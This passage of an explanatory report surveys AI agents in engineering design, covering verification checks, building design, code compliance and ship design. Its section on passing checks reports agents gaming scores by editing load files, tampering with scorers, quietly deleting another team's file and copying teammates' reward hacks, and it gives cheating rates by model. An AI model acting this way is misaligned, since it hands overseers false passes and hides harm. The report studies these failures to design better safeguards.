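| Units and balances | The numbers are consistent with each other and with basic physics | A wrong load used consistently in every file |
| Independent solver | The calculation is right for the problem as stated | A problem stated wrongly, for example with a load left out |
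| Second model as reviewer | Very little, although its objections can reveal omissions | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human engineer | A qualified person finds the brief, the assumptions and the result reasonable | Errors buried in thousands of files |
| Physical test | This object survived this load | Other loads, other copies and years of wear |

**Balance checks** are easy to run and catch more errors than one might expect. Take the aluminium bracket from the previous section, with 500 newtons at the tip of a 100 mm arm. The wall has to push up with 500 newtons and resist a turning effect of 500 × 100, or 50,000 newton-millimetres. A few lines of code can compare these numbers with the solver's results. If the CAD program has renumbered the faces and the load has moved to the middle of the arm, the upward force will still be 500 newtons, but the turning effect will be 25,000 newton-millimetres.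 Similarly, the weights of the ferry's parts must add up to the weight of the water it displaces. However, if an agent typed 300 newtons instead of 500 at the start, the forces would still balance, and only a comparison with the client's original request would expose the error.

An independent solver has to start from the requirement sheet. If it starts from the first agent's mesh file and that file has a misplaced load, it will inherit the error and confirm the wrong answer. It should also run cases the design agents have never seen.

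OWE-Bench shows why unseen cases matter. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task and some example cases, and a separate program then scored their work on hidden cases that an engineer would expect from the task description. Across 14 models, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, and 13 points lower for physical engineering. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the agents overestimated them by 21 points on average. In one attempt at turning drawings into CAD models, Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts exactly, but on similar parts it hadn't seen, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and zero for a bracket.

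Telling the agents to check more carefully made almost no difference. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on the concrete-building task and a page-layout task another hour, with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to validate every change. Scores under the two instructions differed by a tenth of a point. Most agents already checked their work, but against the same few examples. On the concrete buildings, where the examples closely resembled the hidden cases, the gap was at most about three points. A few well-chosen new cases therefore help more than checking the old ones again.

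The agents' own tests are still useful for choosing which of several designs to submit, but they are a poor guide to whether that design is good enough. When the researchers chose among eight attempts by their scores on the examples, they got 71% of the improvement in physical engineering that a perfect choice would have given.

**A second model** can catch problems that no solver checks for, such as a water filter that does nothing about microbes. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common,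 even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also marked other models' wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models as graders and found that both made largely the same mistakes. Neither study involved engineering, and shared errors in multiple-choice answers don't translate directly into a catch rate for design reviews. But the results make it unwise to assume that each added reviewer reduces the risk. Two reviewers that each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% if their misses were independent, but only 30% if they missed the same errors. A reviewing model's objections are worth investigating, but its approval should carry almost no weight.

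**A human engineer** can question the brief, which the automatic checks take as given. Engineers also notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. One saw that a car's airflow mesh was too coarse even though it had passed all ten quality tests. But engineers have limited attention, and reading 1,000 handovers for two minutes each would take 33 hours. A tidy report can also make a bad design look finished, so an engineer who reads only the final summary may miss the design's faults.

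**A physical test** doesn't depend on any model being right. Someone bolts the bracket to a wall, hangs 50 kg from it and measures how far the tip moves. If the distance is far from what the simulation predicted, the simulation was wrong, however many programs agreed with it. But one successful test doesn't show how the bracket will behave after ten years of vibration, or whether the next one from the factory will have a crack in the corner.

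### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

Every check measures a substitute for what the client wants, and an agent that works hard to pass will find where the two differ. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the score itself is flawed. For example, the stent agent proposed a longer stent because the limit on shortening was a percentage, a problem that rewording the limit fixes. In the other, the score is reasonable but the agent can get round it, for instance by editing the file that contains the load, so that file must be locked.

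An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. If it tries enough designs, it will find the easiest one that passes, and a loophole is often easier to find than a good design. The optimisers that exploited a surrogate's mistakes did the same thing. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, which runs Python code on small devices. It sped up the practice programs instead and measured its success only on those.

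Some agents break explicit rules. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

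| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are averages over 25 scenarios, none of which is about engineering design, so they can't be used to predict how often an agent would falsify a stress calculation. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% average as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, and it matters more in a chain. If each of ten agents independently cheated 4.1% of the time, at least one would cheat in 34% of chains, compared with 8% if each cheated 0.8% of the time.

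In OWE-Bench, which comes closer to design work, agents tried to exploit the scoring in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Attempts to tamper with the scoring program never raised a score, because it ran separately with a clean copy of the checking code. Eight other attempts did earn points, which the researchers then removed. Any such count may be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to search its own test logs for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

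Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw in the team's shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

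In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves. The record still showed them code that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. The choice of model also made a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were in programming, but the same could happen in a design chain with a shared memory. If one agent passes an impossible stress limit by quietly lowering the load, the others can read how it did so.

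### Accepting or rejecting a finished design

The following procedure puts these checks in order. Its separation between the agents and the final tests follows OWE-Bench.

1. Before the chain starts, write down the tests that the design must pass and keep some of the cases where the agents can't read them. A hidden case should be one that a competent engineer would expect from the brief, such as someone knocking the bracket sideways.
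2. When the agents report that they have finished, copy the delivered files to a separate computer that they can't reach. Use a clean copy of the checking software.
3. Check the validity, units and balances of every handover, including the early ones. If one fails, return the work to that step and rerun everything that depends on it.
4. Recalculate the critical results with a different solver, starting from the requirement sheet, and run the hidden cases. Decide beforehand how much the two solvers may differ, perhaps 5%.
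5. Give the brief and the design to a model from another developer, without the design agents' discussion. Settle each objection by calculation or by asking an engineer.
6. Have an engineer read the requirement sheet, every assumption that an agent added, the open objections and a random sample of handovers. In a large chain where one handover in twenty is wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one bad one about 95% of the time.
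7. Build and test a prototype if a failure could hurt someone and a prototype is affordable. Where the law requires professional approval, as it often does for buildings and ships, that comes on top.

Engineers should accept the design only if it passes every step. After an honest error, the agent should get one retry, and if the same step fails again, a person should take over. If an agent has changed a test, a load or a requirement without permission, engineers should reject everything it produced, including the parts that look fine. They should then repair the check it exploited and start again with new agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem, but a new agent that received only their written notes cheated only slightly more often than usual.

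The records should let someone outside the project trace any number in the final drawings back to its source. That means keeping the original brief, the origin of each requirement, every version of every handover, the name and version of each model and program, the instructions to each agent, the full log of its commands, the result of every check, and the name of the person who accepted the work.

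Failed attempts are also worth keeping, because their number affects how much confidence a pass deserves. A check that catches 90% of errors lets one wrong design in ten through. If the agents submit twenty different wrong designs, there's an 88% chance that at least one will pass, and someone who sees only that one has no reason to doubt it. The archive should be stored where the design agents can't read it, so that a rejected cheat doesn't become an example for the next agent.

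## Designing buildings

Before building work starts, the owner normally needs a permit, which a public authority grants only after checking the drawings against written rules on matters such as fire safety, structural strength and access. Agents have carried out several of the steps between a client's brief and that permit, but mostly one at a time and on simplified buildings.

### From brief to permit

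The first limits come from the site. Suppose the zoning rules for a plot of 20 by 30 m let a house cover 40% of it and require gaps of 3 m on each side and 5 m at the front and back. The gaps leave 14 by 20 m, or 280 m², but the 40% rule allows only 240 m². If the height limit permits three storeys, the house can have at most 720 m² of floor space. An agent can easily do this arithmetic, but finding every rule that applies to the plot and judging whether the authority would grant an exception is harder. None of the systems below attempts this, although Schmidt gave the job to the second agent in his house example.

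An architect arranges the rooms, a structural engineer sizes the beams and columns, and other engineers design the services (heating, water and power). They increasingly share one file through building information modelling (BIM), which uses a 3D model that records the material, cost and function of its walls, beams and pipes.

| Step | What agents have done in published work | What people still do |
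|---|---|---|
| Site and zoning | Very little | Find the rules, choose the site, negotiate exceptions |
| Layout | Turned a short brief into a model with rooms, walls, doors, windows and a roof | Add what is missing and judge whether the plan works |
| Structure | Analysed beams, trusses and frames, and resized parts that failed | Choose the structural system, confirm the loads, certify the result |
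| Services | Written input files for energy simulations | Nearly all of the design |
| Code check | Written programs that each test one rule | Interpret the rule and decide unclear cases |
| Drawings | Exported drawings and reports from a finished design | Check and sign them |

### Layouts from a written brief

*Text2BIM* (Du, Esser and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents that creates buildings inside Vectorworks, a commercial design program. One agent fills the gaps in the client's request, and an architect agent turns it into a written plan with coordinates. A programmer agent then writes code that calls functions for making walls, floors and windows. Solibri, a commercial model checker, tests the result against 30 rules, for example that doors don't overlap windows and that walls support the roof. A reviewer agent reads the list of faults and advises the programmer on how to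 fix them. If faults remain after three rounds, a person takes over.

The researchers gave the team of agents 25 briefs and ran each one three times with each of three language models from 2025. On most briefs, the finished buildings passed more than 95% of the rules on average. A two-storey hotel with 16 rooms passed all 30 rules in every run, although the agents had no function for making stairs and so left no way to reach the upper floor.

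The score is also generous because the agents had spent up to three rounds fixing violations of the same 30 rules. Four engineers and architects judged the buildings much more harshly by the standards of real projects. Besides the missing stairs, columns and beams, they found walls that were too thin, roofs that stuck out too far without support and doors in illogical places, but they found some of Gemini's floor plans for complex briefs surprisingly realistic. The agents' repairs could also do damage. When walls overlapped on the upper floors of one building, an agent deleted parts of them, which reduced the number of listed faults but weakened the structure.

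Real projects rarely start from an empty file, so agents also need to edit building models that other people have made. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 324 edits. Even a simple edit can involve several objects, since moving a window also means moving the hole in the wall. The best of seven language models scored 49.5 out of 100 on average, and none got more than 3.4% of the edits completely right. The top model scored 69 for geometry but only 38 for the connections between parts, such as the link that makes a door move with its wall.

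Those models are older than today's best, and each agent could run code at most 20 times per edit. But according to *BIBIMBAP* (2026), a benchmark from November, current models still frequently fail when they have to reason about geometry or connections, though they can often complete simple BIM actions when the instruction gives every value.

### Structural calculations

Agents have done better at structural engineering, where a solver can check whether a design works. Luo and colleagues' system handled failure the way a design chain should. When its feedback loop couldn't bring a frame within the code limits, it marked the design as failed and left the decision to an engineer.

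Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, tested whether agents could go from a structural request to a correct report. They ran nine language models on 50 standard tasks, with three attempts at each. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but the model was correct in only 25.0%, and everything up to the report was correct in 22.0%.

When the agents could choose specialised skills for structures such as steel frames or trusses, with matching guidance and validation, they got everything right in 82.9% of attempts. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.3%, and 96.7% when it used the same skills and tools in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. The engineering knowledge in the skills and tools therefore seems to matter more than the program that runs the agent. The agents were much worse at rebuilding a structure from an image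 or a CAD drawing, with 53.2% of attempts correct. This seriously limits their use in renovation, where old drawings may be all the engineer has.

*Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes MASSE, a system of agents organized like a consulting firm. Analyst agents extract loads and code requirements, engineer agents calculate the forces and the strength of each part, and manager agents coordinate the work and decide whether the structure is adequate. Eleven experienced engineers took an average of 132 minutes to complete a standard task, while MASSE took about two minutes.

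The task was to design warehouse racking, which is far simpler than a building. The version that took two minutes ran on GPT-4o and scored 82.7 out of 100 on the benchmark for the whole workflow, so someone has to check its work. If checking takes half an hour, the time saved falls from 98% to about 76%, which is still a lot.

MASSE also provides good evidence on handovers between agents. With neither a shared memory nor a fixed data format, the GPT-4o version scored 47.1. Adding only the memory raised the score to 50.6 and adding only the format raised it to 50.1, but adding both raised it to 82.7. One plausible explanation is that an agent can make little use of a number from an earlier agent unless it is both stored and clearly labelled.

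Most of these tests involve small structures. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing agents usually handle only a few steps, whereas a realistic structural model often takes hundreds or thousands. The chance of completing a task without an error falls as the number of steps grows, so high scores on short tasks are weak evidence that agents could model a building as large as a hospital.

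### An outdated beam

A larger building also gives agents more chances to work from old information. Suppose a layout agent draws a living room with a steel beam that spans 6 m and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre, roughly the weight of two tonnes on each metre. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the bending moment, which determines the stress, is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. The sag is 5wL⁴/(384EI), which is the bookshelf formula with wL as the total load. The structural agent chooses a standard I-shaped beam 300 mm deep, finds that it passes and saves the result.

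The layout agent then widens the room and lengthens the beam to 7.2 m without telling the structural agent. The span is now 1.2 times as long, so the moment increases by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, and the sag by a factor of 1.2⁴, or 2.07.

| | 6 m span | 7.2 m span | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending moment (kilonewton-metres) | 90 | 129.6 | +44% |
| Sag | 19 mm | 40 mm | +107% |
| Permitted sag (span divided by 250) | 24 mm | 28.8 mm | +20% |

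The permitted sag is the limit Luo and colleagues use for such beams. The stretched beam sags 38% more than this, but the saved result is still "19 mm, passed", and the drawing agent has no information showing that it is wrong.

Several checks would miss this error. A file validity check would pass because the longer beam is a closed solid that reaches both supports. A strength check would probably pass too, because a beam of this size in a common grade of steel can take the higher moment. A balance check on the saved analysis would also pass, because the load and the upward force from the supports are both 120 kilonewtons. It would catch the error only if it calculated the load from the span in the current BIM model, which gives 144 kilonewtons.

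The simplest way to catch the error is to compare versions. Qin and colleagues store every result with its revision number and a list of the files it depends on. If the calculation used revision 3 of the layout and the layout is now at revision 4, a short script can mark the calculation as outdated and stop the drawing agent. Comparing versions doesn't show whether the beam is safe, so the structural agent has to rerun the solver and the building-code check, which give 40 mm against a limit of 28.8 mm.

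The next standard size, 330 mm deep, sags 28.3 mm and just passes. But it leaves 30 mm less room for the ducts below it, and the longer span puts 20% more load from this beam on its supports. The results for the ducts, columns and foundations are now outdated too, and the version check should mark them all. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their agents repair the part the checker flagged without tracing the effects on neighbouring parts, which can create new conflicts.

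Ducts, pipes and cables have to fit around the structure and each other, and they often have to move when a wall or beam does. This kind of coupling may be one reason why there has been so little work on agents for building services. An electrical engineer who writes as okaypit reports in *How AI enters AEC Engineering* (AEC stands for architecture, engineering and construction) that the daily workflow has hardly changed in about eight years.

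### Checking a design against the building code

In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to check designs against each rule in the building code. Anyone who can read code can inspect the programs, and they give the same answer every time. If an agent read the building code and judged a design directly, its verdict would be hard to audit and might change from one run to the next. The four researchers work at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency.

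One rule requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. Experts first draw the rule as a flow chart and record whether each parking space in a sample building complies. A planning agent then outlines a program to check the rule, a second agent writes it, and a third runs it on the sample building and reports which results are wrong. The agents repeat this for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then test the program on a second building that the agents haven't seen.

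Even this rule is hard to automate. A program could read the width that a designer stored with the parking space, but that number may be out of date, like the saved result for the beam. Measuring the drawn shape avoids this problem, but if a column juts into the space, none of the four measuring methods that the researchers compare gives the usable width. The programs can therefore return "manual check", which passes the case to a person. They do this for any space at least 10 m long or wide, which is more likely to be a modelling mistake than a real parking space of that size.

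The researchers tested the method on ten rules with four language models. They chose the models to suit different levels of secrecy, since many firms can't send a client's building data to an outside company.

| Model and where it runs | Correct verdicts | Cost per rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, outside provider | 97.6% | $4.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, outside provider | 91.3% | $4.00 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, the organisation's own cloud | 95.4% | $1.20 |
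| GPT-OSS-120B, one small machine on site | 55.6% | $0.56 |

Across the four models, the average was 85.0%, compared with 46.8% for a single agent that never saw the sample building. The open-weight DeepSeek model nearly matched GPT-5.5, so keeping designs private no longer means losing much accuracy, unless everything has to run on one small machine.

These scores are promising, but an authority couldn't yet rely on them. In a building with 1,000 parts to check, 97.6% would mean about 24 wrong or missing verdicts, and a wrongly approved part counts the same as a wrongly rejected one. The researchers also scored the best version of the program from each run. If they picked it by its results on the second building, the figures are somewhat too high.

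The method also leaves a lot of work to people. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) identifies converting written rules into machine-readable form as the main bottleneck in automated checking. In ARCHER, experts still do much of this conversion when they draw the flow charts and label the sample buildings, and the costs in the table exclude their time. Singapore has thousands of rules, and the system treats each one separately, so it wouldn't detect conflicts between them.

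### What firms use in 2026

Most of the industry works very differently from these experiments. In December 2025, the American Society of Civil Engineers reported on the software company Bluebeam's survey of 1,000 professionals (ASCE, 2025). Only 27% used AI in their operations, although 94% of those planned to use it more in 2026. More than half still used paper during design.

Another survey, by the building-code company UpCodes, found that 81% of professionals use AI at least monthly, according to okaypit. Both figures may be right, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email once a month counts in the second survey but might not describe that as using AI in operations. okaypit also concludes from conversations with colleagues that most people use AI superficially, through chat tools on the web.

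Firms that go further mostly apply AI to documents. Building Design+Construction's *AI in AEC* recommends uses such as combining information from several sources, adapting templates to a project and producing structured text. STRUCTURE magazine's undated article *Transforming Structural Engineering* describes AI tools that compare thousands of possible structures, but adds that only a few firms have them and that they are limited to early design.

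Other accounts describe plans and are not evidence of how agents work now. In Thornton Tomasetti's *AI in Structural Engineering* (2026), Robert Otani, the engineering firm's technology chief, expects AI-driven tools and connected workflows to reduce manual effort. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry* describes a possible future in which agents gather the options for solving a problem on site and a lead engineer then approves one.

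The link between Text2BIM and Vectorworks is also a research prototype. *Text-to-Code Generation for Modular Building Layouts in Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes another, a plug-in for Autodesk's Revit that lays out modular housing from a written description. The plug-in's developers trained their models on real housing projects but still found it hard to get code that passed their tests. None of these sources describes agents taking a building from the client's brief to a building permit.

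### Who signs and who is liable

In many countries, a qualified engineer must sign or seal the structural documents for a building. Liang and colleagues note that even load reports for warehouse racks need an engineer's certification in earthquake-prone places such as British Columbia and California. The engineer who signs takes professional responsibility for the result, no matter who or what did the calculation. An agent can't take over this role because it can't hold a licence, be struck off or pay damages.

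If the outdated beam is built and its 40 mm sag cracks the walls and jams the doors, the owner would normally claim against the firm that designed the structure, though the details depend on the country and the contracts. The engineer who signed the design could also face a claim or disciplinary action. Blaming an agent's error about the span would hardly help, since a competent engineer is expected to check that a calculation matches the drawing. The firm could try to recover its loss from the software maker, but software licences commonly exclude or limit such claims.

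MASSE's developers say the system is for research and education only, disclaim all liability for structural failures and leave the risk with the user. In the same paper, they say MASSE can be deployed immediately in professional settings, which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. Engineers should give the disclaimer more weight than that claim. The developers also accept that senior engineers must keep the final responsibility, and they compare the system to a junior engineer who drafts reports for a senior one to verify.

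Professional publications have mainly offered advice so far. STRUCTURE magazine's *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession* encourages engineers to start by experimenting with AI tools and trying to break them. *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, a peer-reviewed article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, calls for strong human oversight and well-managed data. Neither suggests moving responsibility away from the engineer. Through ARCHER, Singapore's agency is developing checking programs that include a route to a human decision and whose code outsiders can inspect. ARCHER is still research and doesn't change who approves a building.

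An engineer's signature on a design is meaningful only if the engineer can find mistakes in it. Liang and colleagues expect systems like theirs to reduce the need for junior engineers. Junior engineers now learn how much sag is plausible by sizing beams themselves, so firms that give all of this work to agents will need another way to train the people who sign.

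## Designing ships

The parts of a ship's design depend on each other more than those of a building, because a ship has to float. A heavy kitchen on the top floor of a house may need a thicker beam under it, but the same kitchen high on a ship makes the hull sit deeper and tip more easily, which can lead to a wider hull, a bigger engine and less cargo. A chain of agents has designed a small boat for sampling water, but the recent research on full-size ships described below has produced data and generative models that agents could use, rather than chains of agents.

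### What a ship design has to settle together

The designer has to settle the shape of the hull, its stability, its steel structure, the engine and fuel, the arrangement of cargo and cabins, and the cost. The ferry's weight loop covered only the hull, engine and weight, and stability adds another loop.

A common measure of stability is the metacentric height. If it is positive, the ship rights itself after a small tilt. If it is negative, the ship won't stay upright. For a box-shaped hull, it equals

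T/2 + B²/(12T) − G,

where T is how deep the hull sits in the water, B is its width and G is the height of the ship's centre of gravity above its bottom, all in metres. Suppose the ferry is a box 50 m long and 14 m wide, weighs the 2,032 tonnes calculated earlier and has its centre of gravity 6.5 m up. The client then asks for another passenger deck, which weighs 200 tonnes and sits 15 m up.

| Design | Weight (tonnes) | Depth in the water | Metacentric height |
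|---|---|---|---|
| Original ferry, 14 m wide | 2,032 | 2.83 m | 0.68 m |
| With the extra deck | 2,232 | 3.11 m | −0.46 m |
| With the extra deck, 15 m wide | 2,232 | 2.90 m | 0.65 m |

Making the hull one metre wider fixes the problem, but the last row leaves out the extra steel. A wider hull also usually needs more power, so the hull, engine and weight agents have to run their loop again. An agent that arranges cabins without seeing the stability figure could do its task perfectly and still produce a ferry that won't float upright.

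Cargo ships have another loop. *GenISys* (Bagazinski and Ahmed, 2026) describes it for bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as grain or ore. The weight of the steel, engine and fuel limits how much cargo the ship can take. The position of the cargo affects how the hull bends, and the bending determines how much steel the hull needs.

### Why there is little to learn from

Machine learning needs many examples, but few ship designs are available. Ten sister ships built from one set of drawings count as only one design. According to *MiDShip* (Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues, 2026), shipyards and design firms also generally keep their structural designs private, and a single firm's collection may be too small for some tasks. By comparison, the car design agents had a database of 8,000 designs.

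Researchers can generate artificial ships instead, but MiDShip, a public data set from October 2026, shows that choosing dimensions at random fails badly. The data set covers the cargo holds of tankers, container ships and bulk carriers. It describes each hold with 120 numbers, including the spacing of the stiffeners, the steel strips that keep a plate from bending. A program turns these numbers into a 3D model, drawings and a parts list, then applies 25 checks, such as minimum plate thickness, which the researchers derived from the rules of the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS).

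| Method | Designs | Passed all 25 checks | Average number of failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dimensions | 6,020 | 0% | 13.2 |
| Search guided by a surrogate | 496 | 64.9% | 0.4 |
| Repair of random designs | 6,237 | 79.4% | 0.3 |

The surrogate predicts how a change will affect the 25 checks, and the search uses these predictions to look for designs that should pass. The repair method instead changes the dimensions in the equation behind each failed check, for example by thickening a plate. GPT-5.6 Sol helped the researchers work out which dimensions affect which check, but no language model helped generate the designs.

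The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the search started from the 25 best random designs, while the repairs started from roughly the better half. The search also produced designs that were much more alike, which makes them less useful as training data.

Many of the remaining failures have the same kind of cause as the outdated beam in the previous section. After a repair, the CAD program moves some stiffeners to line them up with neighbouring parts. This changes their spacing, so a plate that was thick enough for the old spacing may now be too thin.

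Researchers can train models on MiDShip, but its designs may be poor examples for a shipyard to copy. By design, the repairs overshoot the limits by 10 to 60%, which can add steel. They also use the same equations as the final checks, so a wrongly programmed rule would distort both. Bagazinski and colleagues have not compared the results with real ships.

### GenISys and whole bulk carriers

GenISys, from November 2026, applies a similar approach to whole bulk carriers. Its generator sets 133 numbers in 20 groups, covering the hull, power, compartments and structure. An evaluation program calculates the remaining dimensions, distributes the cargo, estimates fuel and cost, and applies 187 engineering checks. None of the 100,000 random designs passed. Repairs produced another 117,999 designs, of which 16,247 (13.8%) passed.

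Bagazinski and Ahmed used the passing designs to train diffusion models, which also power many image generators. Such a model learns to remove random noise added to good examples. To design a ship, it starts with random numbers and removes a little noise in each of 1,000 steps until the numbers describe a plausible design.

The researchers compared three arrangements: one model generating the whole ship, separate models finishing the 20 groups one after another, and 20 models working on their groups together, each given the others' unfinished work at every step. The main test asked for ships with a range of 5,000 nautical miles. A design counted as cheap if it carried cargo for at most £24.56 per tonne. Only a quarter of the passing training designs with a similar range met that limit. The researchers trained each arrangement five times and requested 1,000 designs per run.

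| Arrangement | Passed all checks | Passed and cheap | Average cost per tonne of designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for the whole ship | 51.6% | 51.1% | £17.98 |
| One group after another | 61.3% | 47.5% | £22.30 |
| All groups together | 56.5% | 55.7% | £18.86 |

The models produced the most designs that were both valid and cheap when they worked on all groups together, as the problems of one-way chains would suggest. When they work on the groups one after another, they shape the hull before they receive the required range and can't revise the hull afterwards.

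But that arrangement also had the highest share of valid ships, and it ranks first if the cost limit is relaxed to the median of the training designs. The three systems differed in size, training effort and how strongly they steered towards low cost, so Bagazinski and Ahmed accept that they can't attribute the result to simultaneous generation alone. The result is encouraging but inconclusive evidence for letting groups revise each other's work.

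A separate test showed that much of the success came from reducing the randomness during generation. Without steering, between 15% and 27% of designs passed, depending on the arrangement. Reducing the randomness raised the pass rate to about 55% for all three arrangements, and steering towards valid designs then added only about three percentage points. Less randomness also made the designs more alike, so a designer looking for an unusual ship would have to accept more failures.

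One ship passed all 187 checks, but a shipowner would probably reject it, which shows how far these designs are from practice. Fully loaded, it weighs 51,718 tonnes, of which 30,414 are cargo and 20,678 are the ship itself. Cargo, fuel and other supplies make up 60% of the total, compared with a normal share of about 80% in real bulk carriers. Its deck is about twice as strong in bending as the rule requires. One likely reason for the extra weight is that the training designs came from repairs that aimed 25 to 50% beyond many limits.

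### How agents could use these systems

GenISys and MiDShip are generative models and data, not chains of agents. They don't interpret a brief, choose their next action or decide when to ask for help, but an agent could call them as tools. For example, a coordinating agent might request designs for 1,000 bulk carriers with a given range, discard those that fail the checks and pass a shortlist to an agent that runs slower, more accurate simulations.

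GenISys can also change one group of numbers while keeping the others fixed, which suits an agent that needs to repair a single fault. The researchers tried this on the hopper, the sloping steel structure in the lower corners of a hold, which was by far the most common source of remaining failures. Starting from 100 designs, the version that works on all groups together produced a valid ship in 23.9% of attempts. An agent could retry until a design passed. But GenISys was trained only on bulk carriers, so it can't help with the ferry.

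### The water-sampling boat

In *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework*, Wang, Lo and colleagues (2025), mostly at Imperial College London, used a chain of agents to design a boat that could monitor and sample water in wetlands. Jiang and colleagues cited this autonomous vessel as evidence for their fourth stage of design. People did more of the work than the phrase "minimal direct human design input" in the paper's summary suggests.

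| Agent | What it did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chose a compact boat with two propellers | Set the task and gave feedback |
| Mechanical design | Generated and revised the propeller and hull | Guided the order of the modelling steps |
| Simulation | Ran a simple simulation of smooth water flow around the propeller | Helped substantially with the turbulent-flow simulation |
| Electronics | Worked out how to drive the boat with parts from a small self-balancing car | Supplied the car and its specifications |
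| Software | Wrote the program that controls the motors | Measured the resulting signals |

The agents improved their own work. The first hulls were solid blocks that failed the limits on weight and buoyancy. Later versions were hollow, with internal reinforcement and a curved bow. The electronics agent also made a sensible decision in reusing the car, because the boat can turn without a rudder by running one motor faster than the other.

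The simulations were much weaker. The agent couldn't set up the calculation for a real propeller's turbulent flow by itself. Experts helped it adjust the solver, the mesh and the conditions at the edges of the simulated water until the calculation converged. Wang and colleagues say the results still need detailed validation.

The paper describes the boat as fully functional, but the evidence it reports is narrower. The project produced a working prototype of the propulsion and control system, and measurements confirmed that the motor signals changed correctly for commands such as "forward" and "left". The control program described in the paper follows movement commands and doesn't navigate a wetland on its own. The paper doesn't report a trial on the water or a collected sample, and it leaves waterproofing the electronics to future work.

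### An agent from a ship design centre, tested without a ship

Eight researchers wrote *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), two from the China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan and six from Zhejiang University. They are a different group from the one behind EngDesign. Their system has four agents, which propose a concept, build the CAD model, check it by simulation and optimise it. They tested it on a gas-turbine blade, a machine-tool column and a heat sink for electronics.

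| Test case | Concepts that experts judged valid | Share of simulation work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine blade | 4 of 5 | 70% |
| Machine-tool column | 3 of 5 | 82% |
| Heat sink | 5 of 5 | 78% |

The agents were less independent than the automation figures suggest. Loading the model, entering the material and creating the mesh were fully automatic in all three cases. But the agents had trouble selecting the surfaces where loads, heat or supports act, and people had to do most of this on the blade and the heat sink. This step matters more than its share of the work because a misplaced load makes the whole simulation useless.

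The column also shows the difference between setting up an optimisation and finishing a design. It was supposed to bend by less than 25 micrometres, but it bent by 30.8 in the first simulation. The optimising agent then wrote a program to adjust the dimensions. The paper counts this as a success but doesn't report how far the improved column bends.

None of this shows that the centre uses agents to design ships. General tools for geometry and simulation could be useful there, including for military work, but a ship's stability, weight and arrangement affect one another in a way that none of the three test cases includes.

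### What shipbuilders are using in 2026

The big shipbuilders' programmes combine designing ships, building them with robots, and making ships that sail themselves, which are easy to confuse. Most of the information comes from the companies, and much of it is about plans.

HD Hyundai, a South Korean group, has one of the most detailed plans for design. In February, Siemens (2026) announced that the group had chosen its software for a platform that will carry the same data from design to production. The companies expected to start introducing the platform in 2026 and to use it for operational vessels from 2028. HD Hyundai aims to complete its wider shipyard project by 2030. A nine-figure contract followed in July, which Siemens (2026) says includes software for ship design, simulation, version control and "industrial AI orchestration". The companies also hope to sell the approach to commercial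 and naval shipbuilders in the United States.

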